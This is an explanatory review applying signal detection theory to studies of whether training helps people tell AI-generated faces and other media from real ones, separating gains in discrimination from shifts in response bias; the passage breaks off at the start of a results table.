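# Does Training People to Spot AI Fakes Improve Discrimination or Only Shift Response Bias?

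## How is better discrimination told apart from a change in response bias?

Detection training aims to help people tell AI-generated faces, photographs, voices, videos and texts from real or human-made ones. The courses are short, often between five minutes and half an hour, and many point out typical errors in AI output or let learners practise with feedback. To test whether a course works, researchers show people a mix of both kinds of item and ask them to say whether each one is real or AI-made. They then compare trained people with untrained people, or the same people before and after training.

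A person's verdict depends on both discrimination, which is how well they separate AI-made from real items, and response bias, which is how much evidence they need before saying "AI". Training can change either. Researchers can measure the two separately using signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s.

Suppose a class judges 100 AI-made faces and 100 photographs of real people, one at a time and in random order. The class catches 50 of the AI faces before a lesson and 70 afterwards, on new faces of the same difficulty. The class could have become better at telling the two apart, or it could have only become more suspicious and started calling more of the real photographs AI as well. The number of caught fakes alone doesn't show which happened, since someone who answers "AI" every time catches all 100. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training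 human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found a rise of the same size. Untrained people with ordinary face-recognition skills caught 31% of AI faces, and a separate group with about five minutes of training caught 51%.

This problem predates AI fakes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of hypnosis, which sometimes helps people recall more but also makes them report more things that never happened. Hypnosis may improve memory, or it may only make people more willing to report memories they are unsure of. They also cite factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and correcting it would not help an inspector who could no longer see the faults.

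### Hits, false alarms, d′ and c

In a single-item task, a person sees one item at a time and judges it real or AI. Two rates fully describe the results. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI-made items that the person calls AI. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of real items that the person calls AI. These two are enough because the person misses 1 − H of the AI-made items and accepts 1 − F of the real ones.

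The theory assumes that every face leaves the viewer with some overall impression of artificiality. AI faces usually leave a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary within each group, so some photographs of real people look faker than some AI faces. Plotted along a line from weak to strong, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for real faces and one for AI faces. The viewer picks a point on the line, called the criterion, and says "AI" whenever the impression exceeds it. H is the share of the area under the AI curve that lies beyond the criterion, and F is the corresponding share for the real curve. Lowering the criterion raises both rates, so the viewer can raise H while reducing F only if the curves overlap less.

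Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, counted in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. About 84% of the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its centre, so z(0.84) is about 1. Similarly, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. The conversion matters because a bell curve is thick in the middle and thin at the ends, so a small move of the criterion changes a hit rate near 50% much more than one near 95%. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell the two groups apart. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, d′ is 2 and the criterion is half a standard deviation above the centre of the lower curve, which gives 93% hits and 31% false alarms.

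Response bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the point where the two curves cross, halfway between their centres:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When AI is the thing to detect, a negative c means people lean towards answering "AI", a positive c means they lean towards "real", and 0 means they lean neither way.

Not everyone uses this convention. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors drop the minus sign, and a researcher who treats the real face as the thing to detect also reverses the sign of c. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, measures the criterion from the centre of the lower curve instead of the midpoint. In one of Landy's worked examples, an observer has 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in 60, which gives a c of 0.385 by Landy's definition and −0.20 by the formula above. Comparing c across papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines it.

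### The class, worked through

The formulas also require the class's false-alarm rate. Suppose that before the lesson, the class wrongly labeled 30 of the 100 real photographs as AI. The table compares that starting point with the results of two lessons. One only makes people more suspicious, and the other doubles their d′ and leaves c unchanged. Accuracy is the share of all 200 answers that are correct.

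| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 60% |
| After a lesson that only adds suspicion | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 | 60% |
| After a lesson that only improves discrimination | 60.4% | 21.6% | 1.05 | 0.26 | 69% |

The lesson that taught nothing about AI faces raised hits (fakes correctly caught) by 20 points, while the other lesson raised them by 10. Ranking the two lessons by hits would therefore favor the wrong one.

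Accuracy gives the right answer in this table only because of the numbers chosen. The suspicious class moved from 0.26 on one side of the neutral point to 0.26 on the other, so it lost as much on real faces as it gained on AI ones. But a person with a d′ of 1 who leans heavily towards "real", at c = 0.8, catches 38% of the fakes, raises a false alarm on 10% of the real photographs, and scores about 64%. If a lesson removes only the lean, hits rise to 69%, false alarms to 31%, and accuracy to about 69%. The class in the table that reached that score had to double its d′. Subtracting false alarms from hits has the same problem, since the difference grows from 0.29 to 0.38 although discrimination has stayed the same.

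Accuracy also depends on the mix of items. Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, imagines a speed-dating event at which 15% of partners are truly interested. Men and women detect interest equally well (d′ = 0.5), but the men lean towards answering "interested" (c = −0.3) and the women towards "not interested" (c = 0.3). The women are correct 67.5% of the time and the men 51.4%, so a researcher with only the accuracy scores would wrongly conclude that women are more perceptive.

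AI systems that judge images can show the same pattern in extreme form. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the model Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of AI portraits, while humans caught 84.7%. But the model correctly identified only 31.8% of the real photographs, compared with 85.7% for the humans. These overall rates give the model a d′ of about 1.3 and a c near −1.1, and the humans a d′ of about 2.1 and a c near 0, so the model was clearly worse at telling AI portraits from real ones even though it caught more fakes.

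### The ROC curve

If a person's d′ stays fixed while their criterion moves from very strict to very lax, hits (H) and false alarms (F) both rise from 0 to 100%. Plotting H against F then gives a bowed line called the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Each level of d′ has its own curve, and a higher d′ brings the curve closer to the upper left corner, where there are many hits and few false alarms. As Samara explains, a change in bias moves a person along one curve, while a change in discrimination moves them to a different curve. In the suspicious class, false alarms rose from 30% to 50% and hits from 50% to 70%, and both pairs of rates lie on the same curve.

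The area under the curve measures discrimination. It is 0.5 for someone who cannot tell the groups apart and 1 for someone who never makes mistakes. Researchers can trace the curve by asking people to rate how sure they are, without asking them to change criterion. On a scale from 1 ("certainly real") to 6 ("certainly AI"), researchers first count only the sixes as "AI", then the fives and sixes, and so on, which gives five points on the curve.

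Confidence ratings can reveal discrimination that yes-or-no answers hide. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot test in which four commercial language models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. All four did badly on the yes-or-no answers, labelling at most 16% of the AI messages as AI, but their confidence ratings differed widely. For Claude Opus 4.6, the area under the curve was between 0.69 and 0.90, so it ranked the messages fairly well even though it answered "human" nearly every time. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was between 0.20 and 0.34, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training that only made the models more willing to answer "AI" would have helped Claude Opus 4.6 a great deal, but it would have increased GPT-5.4-mini's false alarms faster than its hits.

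Many misinformation studies use rating scales rather than yes-or-no answers, and measure discernment as the difference between the average ratings people give to true and false items. Higham and colleagues show that this difference also depends on where people place their response criteria along the scale, so a shift in criteria can look like better discernment. They recommend using the area under the ROC curve instead.

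### Showing two items side by side

An experiment can also remove the criterion altogether by using a side-by-side task, in which the person sees one real and one AI item together and picks the AI one. General suspicion doesn't help, because the person must choose exactly one of the two, so the choice depends only on which item looks more artificial.

The share of pairs that a person gets right in a side-by-side task should equal the area under that person's ROC curve, which equals Φ(d′/√2). Φ, the reverse of z, turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. For the class before its lesson, this formula gives 64%. The result is still 64% after the lesson in suspicion, but 77% after the lesson that doubled d′. The formula holds, and d′ is free of response bias, only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide.

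A different kind of bias can still affect this task. Landy points out that people often favour one of the two positions, say the second picture, whatever it contains. When the experimenter places the AI item at random, this preference pulls the score towards 50% but cannot make a person look suspicious or trusting. The larger limitation is that a side-by-side score does not measure the criterion, and outside the laboratory a profile picture usually appears alone. Only a single-item task can show how many genuine people a trained person will wrongly reject.

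### When d′ falls below zero

The untrained people in the experiment by Gray and colleagues had an average d′ of −0.49 and c of 0.34. Someone with those values would label about 28% of AI faces and about 46% of real faces as AI. This is hyperrealism, the finding that some AI faces pass for real more often than photographs of real people do.

These people plainly had a bias towards answering "real", but such a bias cannot produce a negative d′. If AI faces look even slightly more artificial than real ones on average, more of the AI curve than of the real curve lies beyond the criterion wherever the viewer sets it, so the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. A d′ reliably below zero therefore means that the real faces looked more artificial to viewers, on average, than the AI faces did. Laubrock makes the same point about language models, where a bias towards "human" shifts the criterion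 for all texts alike and cannot make the evidence for "AI" stronger in human texts than in AI ones.

Stanislaw and Todorov mention two more ordinary causes of a negative score, chance variation in a small sample and people mixing up the response buttons. Neither fits here, because Gray and colleagues had 61 people in this group and found a similar average, −0.47, in a second control group of 62. They also ran the side-by-side task with new participants, and both untrained control groups picked the AI face in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

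*Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, an announcement from the Australian National University, offers an explanation for a negative d′. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and untrained people take those qualities as signs that a face is human. On this account, they notice a real difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A person who got 42% of pairs right would get 58% by reversing every answer, so a negative d′ means that the person has usable information. Training might therefore raise d′ by correcting how people interpret these qualities, without improving their perception.

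### What training would leave in the data

A course can improve discrimination, shift response bias, or do both at once. Rearranging the two formulas shows what each would do to the rates:

change in z(H) = ½(change in d′) − (change in c)

change in z(F) = −½(change in d′) − (change in c)

An improvement in discrimination alone raises the hit rate and lowers the false-alarm rate by the same amount on the z scale. It also moves people to a higher ROC curve and raises their side-by-side scores. If the only change is a shift in bias towards answering "AI", both rates rise by the same amount on that scale and side-by-side scores don't change. A study that reports only hit rates can't separate the two effects, because either one raises the hit rate.

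A modest drop in c alongside a rise in d′ is weak evidence that a lesson made people more suspicious. Rising false alarms are much better evidence. If hits in the class rise from 50% to 70% while false alarms stay at 30%, d′ doubles to 1.05 and c drops from 0.26 to 0. This drop occurs because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which moves when the curves separate. Landy measures the criterion from the centre of the real curve instead. By that measure it has not moved, and the class demands as much evidence as before.

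Gray and colleagues found changes in both discrimination and response bias. d′ was −0.49 in the untrained group and −0.07 in the trained group, while c was 0.34 and 0.00. The change in d′ accounted for about two fifths of the rise in hits on the z scale, and the change in c accounted for the other three fifths. The side-by-side task also suggests better discrimination, with 42% of pairs correct without training and 48% with it. Training therefore did more than make people suspicious, but the trained group did not differ reliably from chance in either task. Reporting only that the trained group caught 20 percentage points more fakes would be accurate, but it would leave out both the role of response bias and the chance-level performance.

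Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, found a pattern closer to a gain in discrimination alone. They tested 32 American intelligence analysts before and after a 30-minute lesson, using the same two formulas with AI as the thing to detect. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), and c moved by −0.12, which could be chance (p = 0.23). With only 32 people, however, a real shift in c could fail to reach significance. If −0.12 is the true figure, it accounts for two fifths of the rise in the hit rate on the z scale, but the gain in d′ does not depend on whether c shifted.

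## How well do untrained people do, and which way do they lean?

On average, untrained people get slightly more than half of their answers right, and they accept fakes as real more often than they reject real items as fake. But the results differ greatly between experiments. With some AI-generated faces, people do worse than chance, while with others they get about two thirds right.

### Average accuracy

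*As good as chance* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled results from 56 papers, covering 86,155 participants. All tested people on high-quality deepfakes, meaning AI-generated content made to pass as real. The table gives average accuracy for each medium.

| Medium | Results pooled | Average accuracy | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
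| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All media | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

Every interval includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues conclude that people perform at chance. That conclusion describes only the average, and some of the intervals are very wide. Based on the eight audio results, for example, people could be either good or bad at recognising synthetic speech.

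The meta-analysis pooled accuracy, odds ratios and d′, but not the criterion (c), so it could not measure response bias directly. Its odds ratio, which Diel and colleagues convert into a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, suggests a lean towards answering "real". If that figure covers only fakes, and the tests had equal numbers of real and fake items, an overall accuracy of 55.5% would mean people got about 72% of the real items right. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.3 and a c of about 0.4, a clear lean towards "real". This reconstruction is rough because the two pooled figures come from different sets of results.

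The evidence is better for still images of faces. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found 56.1% accuracy, reliably above chance. People judged real faces more accurately than fake ones. That pattern always gives a positive c, so it is also evidence of a lean towards "real". The size of both effects varied widely between studies.

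Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested people on text, images or voices. Of the 34 accuracy estimates in the review, eight were reliably above 50% and one was reliably below. Ramos concludes that people generally do no better than chance, but the review's method makes it hard for small studies to show otherwise, because it calculates the interval around each estimate from the number of people, regardless of how many judgments each person made. In one study, two raters recognised AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but under this method the result doesn't count as reliably better than chance.

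Scores from before 2025 mostly describe older generators. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies from December 2023 or earlier, most of which used videos with swapped faces or altered lip movements. Average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.4% when researchers asked directly whether an item was fake, but the studies measured performance in too many ways to combine their results. Scores in recent work also depend on the generator. In one experiment that Ramos reviewed, people identified 63.7% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev.

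### Faces that look more real than photographs

The best-known evidence of hyperrealism comes from StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020. Nightingale and Farid (2022) found that people could not tell its faces from photographs. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, separated those results by race. Participants judged 69.5% of the White AI faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of the real White faces. For faces of other races, the figures were 50.5% for AI faces and 51.3% for real ones. Miller and colleagues attribute the difference to the generator's training images, about 69% of which showed White people.

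They then ran a new experiment with 124 White adults in the United States. Each participant saw 50 AI faces and 50 photographs of real people, one at a time, and judged whether each was human or AI. All the faces were White, the photographs matched the AI faces in features such as posture and expression, and none of the AI faces had obvious visual errors. Participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones. Four of the five faces they most often judged human were AI-generated, and four of the five they most often judged AI were real.

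Average d′ was −0.49, the same as in one of the untrained groups that Gray and colleagues tested. The overall rates give a c of about 0.22, a bias towards answering "real".

Hyperrealism also occurs with newer generators and isn't limited to White faces. In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier (2026) used faces from ChatGPT-4o and poor-quality webcam photographs of real people. Most participants took the AI faces for real, and they did so more often when the two faces on screen matched in race and gender. Since the faces were the same in both conditions, the effect depends partly on what people compare a face with. The webcam photographs may have increased hyperrealism, because viewers who notice that one picture is more polished still have to decide whether polish indicates a real person or an AI. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* did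 not find hyperrealism in cloned voices.

The effect may be stronger in older people. *Deepfake faces appear "hyperreal." These brain scans may explain why*, a University of Florida announcement from November 2026, describes a study in which 126 people aged 18 to 89 had their brains scanned while they rated how real 80 faces looked, half of them AI-generated. Younger and older adults both rated the AI faces as more real than the photographs, and the effect was stronger in the older adults. The anterior insula, a region that helps people notice important or suspicious information, was less active when participants viewed AI faces, and weaker activity was associated with higher ratings of realism. This correlation doesn't establish that the weaker response caused the mistake, and it can't explain the age difference, because activity in the region did not differ significantly between the age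 groups. Evidence on age from other media is mixed. Somoray and colleagues found one study in which older people were worse at detecting deepfakes and three in which age made no difference.

### Which cues people misread

Miller and colleagues looked for the causes of hyperrealism by asking 610 other people to rate the same faces on 14 attributes, such as attractiveness, symmetry and familiarity. The raters did not know that any of the faces were AI-generated. The researchers tested whether each attribute differed between AI and real faces, and whether it influenced the judgments in the first experiment.

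Facial proportions misled people most. AI faces looked better proportioned than real ones, but participants took good proportions as a sign of a real person. AI faces also seemed more familiar and less memorable, and participants wrongly associated both qualities with real people. They used attractiveness, symmetry and consistent lighting correctly, but these cues had less influence in total. This only partly supports the explanation from the Australian National University, which also listed symmetry and attractiveness among the qualities people misinterpret.

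Participants completely ignored some useful cues, such as how average a face looked, meaning how little it would stand out in a crowd. AI faces looked more average than real ones, and researchers often suggest that this is why they seem so real. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested this idea by measuring 478 points on each of 1,200 faces. The AI faces were closer to the average real face. But among faces from the same source, people were no more likely to misjudge the more average ones, which counts against averageness as a direct cause. The measurements capture only the shape of a face, so they may miss other things that make it look average, such as smooth skin.

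Miller and colleagues also trained a machine-learning classifier to separate AI faces from real ones using only the 14 human ratings. It correctly identified 93 of the 100 AI faces and 95 of the 100 real ones, for an accuracy of 94% and a d′ of about 3.1. The raters had therefore perceived enough to separate the two groups almost perfectly, even though participants who tried to tell them apart had a negative d′. An individual viewer would probably not reach 94%, because the classifier used ratings averaged over about 20 people per attribute and learned from labelled examples from the same generator. The best participant in the first experiment reached 80%.

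### Are people with exceptional face recognition better?

Super-recognisers are people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 of them with 89 motivated people whose face recognition was good but not exceptional. Both groups judged 200 faces, half of them AI-generated, according to *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026). The super-recognisers got 57.3% right and the comparison group 50.7%.

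Dunn and colleagues also report that super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15%. If this means percentage points, typical people got about 42% right, which matches the rates that Miller and colleagues found. In that case, exceptional face recognition would mostly protect people from hyperrealism and add only a little ability beyond that. Gray and colleagues' untrained super-recognisers had an average d′ of 0.02, which is at chance but above the negative scores of the other groups.

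The super-recognisers tended to label very average faces as AI, which is the correct way to use that cue. The comparison group did not, and relied heavily on age, often assuming that older-looking faces were real. When Dunn and colleagues simulated group decisions, combining the answers of eight super-recognisers improved accuracy considerably, but combining the comparison group's answers did not help. This makes sense, because pooling removes random errors but cannot add information that the individual answers lack.

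Skills other than face recognition also matter. Gilbert (2026) notes in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that some people in the comparison group did better than some super-recognisers. Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026) reports that general object recognition best predicted success, and that people's scores stayed stable when researchers retested them. Gauthier's experiments suggest that this skill might help people label the images correctly. Most participants could separate the webcam photographs from the ChatGPT faces well, but many had the labels the wrong way round. Those with better object recognition were more likely to work out which group was which.

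### Where the lean towards "real" disappears

People can lean towards "real" even when they discriminate fairly well. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 people 20 photographs of real faces and 20 faces generated by Adobe Firefly, a newer type of generator than StyleGAN2. Participants first saw four labelled examples of each kind and had three practice trials. They got 65.5% right and showed no hyperrealism, but they leaned towards "real".

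Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, found no lean either way. Their 54 participants judged AI-generated faces from the website Generated Photos and real faces from a research database, all in grey and cropped to remove the hair. They were about 65% accurate on both real and generated faces. The table compares the three experiments, and a positive c means a lean towards "real" in all of them.

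| Experiment | Source of AI faces | AI faces called AI | Real faces called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | 34% | 49% | −0.49 | 0.22 |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 57% | 26% | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos | 65% | 35% | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The c for Miller and colleagues and the d′ for Sulimani and colleagues are calculated from the overall rates. The first two experiments have almost the same c but very different d′, so hyperrealism and the lean towards "real" are separate effects. Cropping or the choice of photographs may have removed the lean in the third experiment, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

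The lean toward judging things authentic also appears with content other than faces. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) found it for several kinds of content, most strongly for social media posts. Ivory and colleagues found a small lean for voices. They suggest that people assume things are authentic unless they have a reason to suspect otherwise. Since participants in detection experiments know that some items are fake, the lean may be stronger in everyday life.

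A warning can also push people the other way. PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* describes an experiment in which people first rated photographs of faces and then learned that some might be AI-generated. The faces were real, but many participants came to believe some were fake. An untrained person's criterion therefore depends partly on what researchers tell them about the test. To measure how a course changes response bias, a study needs an untrained comparison group that receives the same information about the fakes.

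### How far people can trust their own confidence

Miller and colleagues asked participants after each judgment how confident they were. Participants who misjudged more AI faces were more confident in their judgments of AI faces (r = 0.39). Meta-d′, which measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, was negative for 59% of participants, who tended to be surer when they were wrong.

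Misreading cues could produce this pattern even if people have no separate difficulty judging their own accuracy. A person who thinks that good proportions indicate a real face will be most confident about the best-proportioned faces, and many of those are AI-generated. Participants with a lower d′ also tended to have a lower meta-d′ (r = 0.48), which is consistent with this explanation.

Confidence is a better guide to accuracy when people can tell real from fake. In the experiment by Dunn and colleagues, super-recognisers were more often right when they felt confident, while the comparison group showed no such relationship. Ivory and colleagues found that people were somewhat more confident in their correct answers about faces than in their incorrect ones. For voices, where d′ was only 0.20, people tended to be slightly more confident when they were wrong.

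Yet participants felt about as confident with voices as with faces, averaging 3.79 and 3.74 on a five-point scale. People who were confident on one task were usually confident on the other, although their d′ scores on the two tasks were almost unrelated. Confidence may therefore depend more on the person than on their performance. Sulimani and colleagues also found that more confident participants were no more accurate. But they asked each participant for only one confidence rating, at the end, so we can't tell from their result whether people were more confident in their correct answers.

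Some of this confidence may come from experience with older generators. Gilbert notes that distorted teeth, badly attached ears and glasses that merged into the face used to give AI faces away, but the most realistic ones no longer have such obvious flaws. Amy Dawel, a psychologist who worked on both *AI Hyperrealism* and *Too good to be true*, adds that people who have tried popular AI tools often assume they can still tell the difference because they haven't seen faces from the most advanced generators.

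## What happens when people are taught the visible flaws of AI faces?

Flaw training teaches people to look for typical errors in AI faces, such as an extra tooth or mismatched earrings. Most experiments on it have used faces from StyleGAN2 or its 2021 successor, StyleGAN3. Trained people catch more AI faces than untrained people do, but they often mistake more photographs of real people for fakes as well.

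### Tutorials and written advice

Nightingale and Farid also tested a short tutorial on the flaws of StyleGAN2 faces. Each participant judged 128 faces, half of them real, and learned after every answer whether it was right. The 219 people in this experiment got 59.0% right. In a separate experiment without the tutorial or the feedback, 315 people got 48.2% right.

Added suspicion cannot explain this difference. The untrained people had a d′ of −0.09 and almost no response bias. At that d′, no change of criterion could have raised their accuracy above 50%, and a score of 59% requires a d′ of at least 0.45. The trained people therefore discriminated better, but training may not be the whole reason. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) point out in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces* that Nightingale and Farid did not assign people to the two experiments at random,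 so the groups may have differed from the start. The design also can't separate the effect of the tutorial from that of the feedback.

Bray and colleagues randomly assigned 280 people to four groups. The control group did an unrelated task, ranking greeting messages. A second group looked at 20 StyleGAN2 faces and learned only that all of them were AI-generated. The other two groups read a list of ten typical flaws, such as strange clothing fabric, asymmetrical glasses and impossible backgrounds, with two example faces for each. One of these groups also saw the list beneath every test image. Everyone then judged 20 faces, drawn from 50 photographs and 50 AI faces that the researchers had not screened for flaws.

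The d′ and c values in the table come from each group's average rates, so they only approximate the average of individual scores. The same applies to the values for the next two experiments.

| Group | AI faces called AI | Real faces called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52% | 32% | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Saw 20 labelled AI faces | 62% | 40% | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Read the advice | 62% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.05 |
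| Read the advice and saw reminders | 69% | 40% | 0.76 | −0.12 |

In Bray and colleagues' study, hits rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, but false alarms rose too. Overall accuracy was 59.7% in the control group and 64.3% in the group with reminders, and the differences between the four groups could be due to chance. Seeing labelled AI faces shifted response bias and left discrimination almost unchanged. Discrimination (d′) was about 0.2 higher in the two advice groups than in the control group. This may be a small real gain, but the researchers chose a sample size to detect moderate differences, and 20 faces per person give a noisy score.

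Participants were also asked to explain each answer. When they labelled a face AI, the listed flaw they cited most often was accessories that didn't make sense, but they cited it almost as often for real photographs as for AI faces. They cited strange fabric and mismatched earrings less often, but were usually right when they did. A flaw helps people discriminate only if it is more common in AI images than in real photographs, and real people also wear odd accessories.

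### More fakes caught, more photographs rejected

In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to judge 16 faces, half of them real. Then 95 people took a lesson while the other 89 had an optional five-minute coffee break, and everyone judged 16 new faces. The lesson taught people to examine a face region by region, starting with the ears and eyes, and to look for flaws in skin texture, symmetry, accessories and background.

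Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.1% in the trained group and stayed at about 68% in the control group. The final difference of 2.79 percentage points between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). But trained people correctly identified 79% of the AI faces, compared with 58% for the controls, and mistook 37% of the real faces for AI, compared with 22%. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance.

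The trained group's d′ (discrimination) rose from about 0.94 to 1.15, while its c (response bias) fell from 0.30 to −0.24. In the control group, d′ stayed at about 0.99 and c at about 0.3. The change in bias accounts for roughly five sixths of the rise in the trained group's z-transformed hit rate. After the lesson, the group was biased towards answering "AI" almost as strongly as it had been towards answering "real" before, which is why accuracy changed so little.

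The small gain in discrimination came from the StyleGAN2 faces, which made up half of the AI faces. The other half came from a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that turns random noise into an image step by step. Before the lesson, the trained group caught 89% of the diffusion faces but only 25% of the StyleGAN2 faces, barely more than the 22% of real photographs they called AI. Afterwards, they caught 95% of the diffusion faces and 63% of the StyleGAN2 faces. After accounting for the rise in false alarms, d′ rose from about 0.1 to 0.7 for StyleGAN2 faces and stayed at about 2.0 for diffusion faces. Each half of the test had only four faces of each kind, so these figures may depend heavily on the particular images.

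A larger gain in discrimination appears in work by Chen, Seo and colleagues, in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*. Their 237 participants judged 32 faces, took a lesson, judged 32 more, took another lesson and judged a final 32. Half of the faces were real, a quarter came from StyleGAN2 and a quarter from StyleGAN3. The researchers assigned each person to one of three courses:

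- **Flaws:** people studied enlarged examples of errors in accessories, skin texture and backgrounds.
- **Generation:** people looked at sets of three real photographs and, after each set, pressed a button to see an AI face of the same race and gender.
- **Both:** people took the flaw lesson and then the generation lesson.

Across all three courses, hits rose from 52.0% to 71.3% after the first lesson, while correct answers on real faces fell from 64% to 59.2%. d′ therefore rose from about 0.41 to 0.79, and c fell from about 0.15 to −0.16. Better discrimination accounts for about two fifths of the rise in hits on the z scale. Everyone took a lesson, so practice might have contributed. But the control group tested by Rehman and colleagues did not improve with practice, and Chen and colleagues note that Nightingale and Farid's trained participants did not improve over 128 faces, even with feedback.

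All the AI faces in the lessons came from StyleGAN3. The StyleGAN2 faces in the test came from Nightingale and Farid, who had excluded images with obvious flaws, and people found them much harder to detect throughout. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that after the first lesson, hits on StyleGAN2 faces rose from 36% to 59%, and d′ from about 0 to 0.45. For StyleGAN3 faces, d′ rose from about 0.8 to 1.2. The gains are almost equal, so people seem to have learned something that also worked on the less obviously flawed faces, although Chen and colleagues take the greater difficulty of StyleGAN2 faces as a sign that the new skill did not transfer well. Some participants said they had started noticing errors that the lessons hadn't covered, such as odd teeth, or had begun to pay more attention to detail.

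In *AI Synthesised Faces*, McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor (2025) have since reported preliminary results in which a flaw tutorial shifted response bias with hardly any gain in discrimination. They tested the tutorial on faces from diffusion models and from generative adversarial networks, the family that includes StyleGAN. Trained people got 62.0% right and untrained people 55.0%, a statistically reliable difference. But discrimination (d′) was 0.34 with training and 0.26 without, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.36), while response bias (c) was −0.56 with training and 0.01 without.

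The trained group answered "AI" so often that its accuracy would have been about 56% if half of the test faces had been real. The published scores are consistent with a test in which about two thirds of the faces were AI-generated. On such a test, calling more faces AI raises accuracy even if people get no better at telling AI faces from real ones. The values of d′ and c also imply that trained people called about 65% of the real photographs AI, compared with about 44% for untrained people.

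### Why lessons that show only fakes raise false alarms

The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence that studying only flaws makes people reject more real faces. Among participants who did so, correct answers on real faces fell from 59.1% after the first lesson to 54% after the second. The falls were much smaller on the generation course (from 56.9% to 56%) and the combined course (from 61.7% to 60.5%).

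The contrast was sharper among people who had scored above the median before training. On the flaw course, their accuracy on real faces fell from 75.8% to 62.1% after the first lesson and 53.7% after the second. People on the generation course finished at 71.9%, and those on the combined course at 69.7%. Part of the initial fall is expected, because people selected for high scores usually score lower when tested again. However, selection should affect all three courses alike, so it doesn't explain why only the flaw course produced a large further fall after the second lesson.

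Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples, since the flaw lessons showed only AI faces while the other two courses also included photographs that people knew were real. Someone who sees a blurred hairline in one AI face after another learns that AI faces can have blurred hairlines, but not how often photographs have them too. In signal detection terms, the lesson teaches people about the AI curve but not the real curve, and they need both to choose a sensible criterion. Without examples of ordinary oddities in photographs, they may treat every oddity as evidence of AI.

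Results from the group that saw 20 labelled AI faces in Bray and colleagues' experiment support part of this explanation. Nobody told these people about flaws, yet they called more real photographs AI than the control group did, with almost the same d′. But seeing so many AI faces may also have led them to expect more of them in the test, which would lower their criterion even if they had not misjudged what real faces look like.

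The evidence that real examples prevent the problem is weaker. On the flaw course, the drop in overall accuracy after the second lesson was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and the analysis of people above the median was exploratory. False alarms also rose at first even when the lessons included real photographs. After one lesson, people on the generation course did worse on real faces than those on the flaw course. They had seen real faces but had not practised judging them, so they had no chance to learn that they were rejecting too many.

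### Flaws combined with practice and feedback

The five-minute training that Gray and colleagues designed did include such practice. People first saw six StyleGAN3 faces with an explanation of what was wrong in each, such as a tooth in the exact centre of the mouth or an odd-looking hairline. They then judged ten faces from a set of real and AI examples, with feedback after each answer, and finally looked at the flaws again. The test used 80 photographs and 80 new StyleGAN3 faces. None had hats or glasses, so people could not rely on flaws in those accessories.

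The table gives results for super-recognisers and for ordinary viewers recruited through a website. The false-alarm rates come from Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*.

| Group | People | AI faces called AI | Real faces called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
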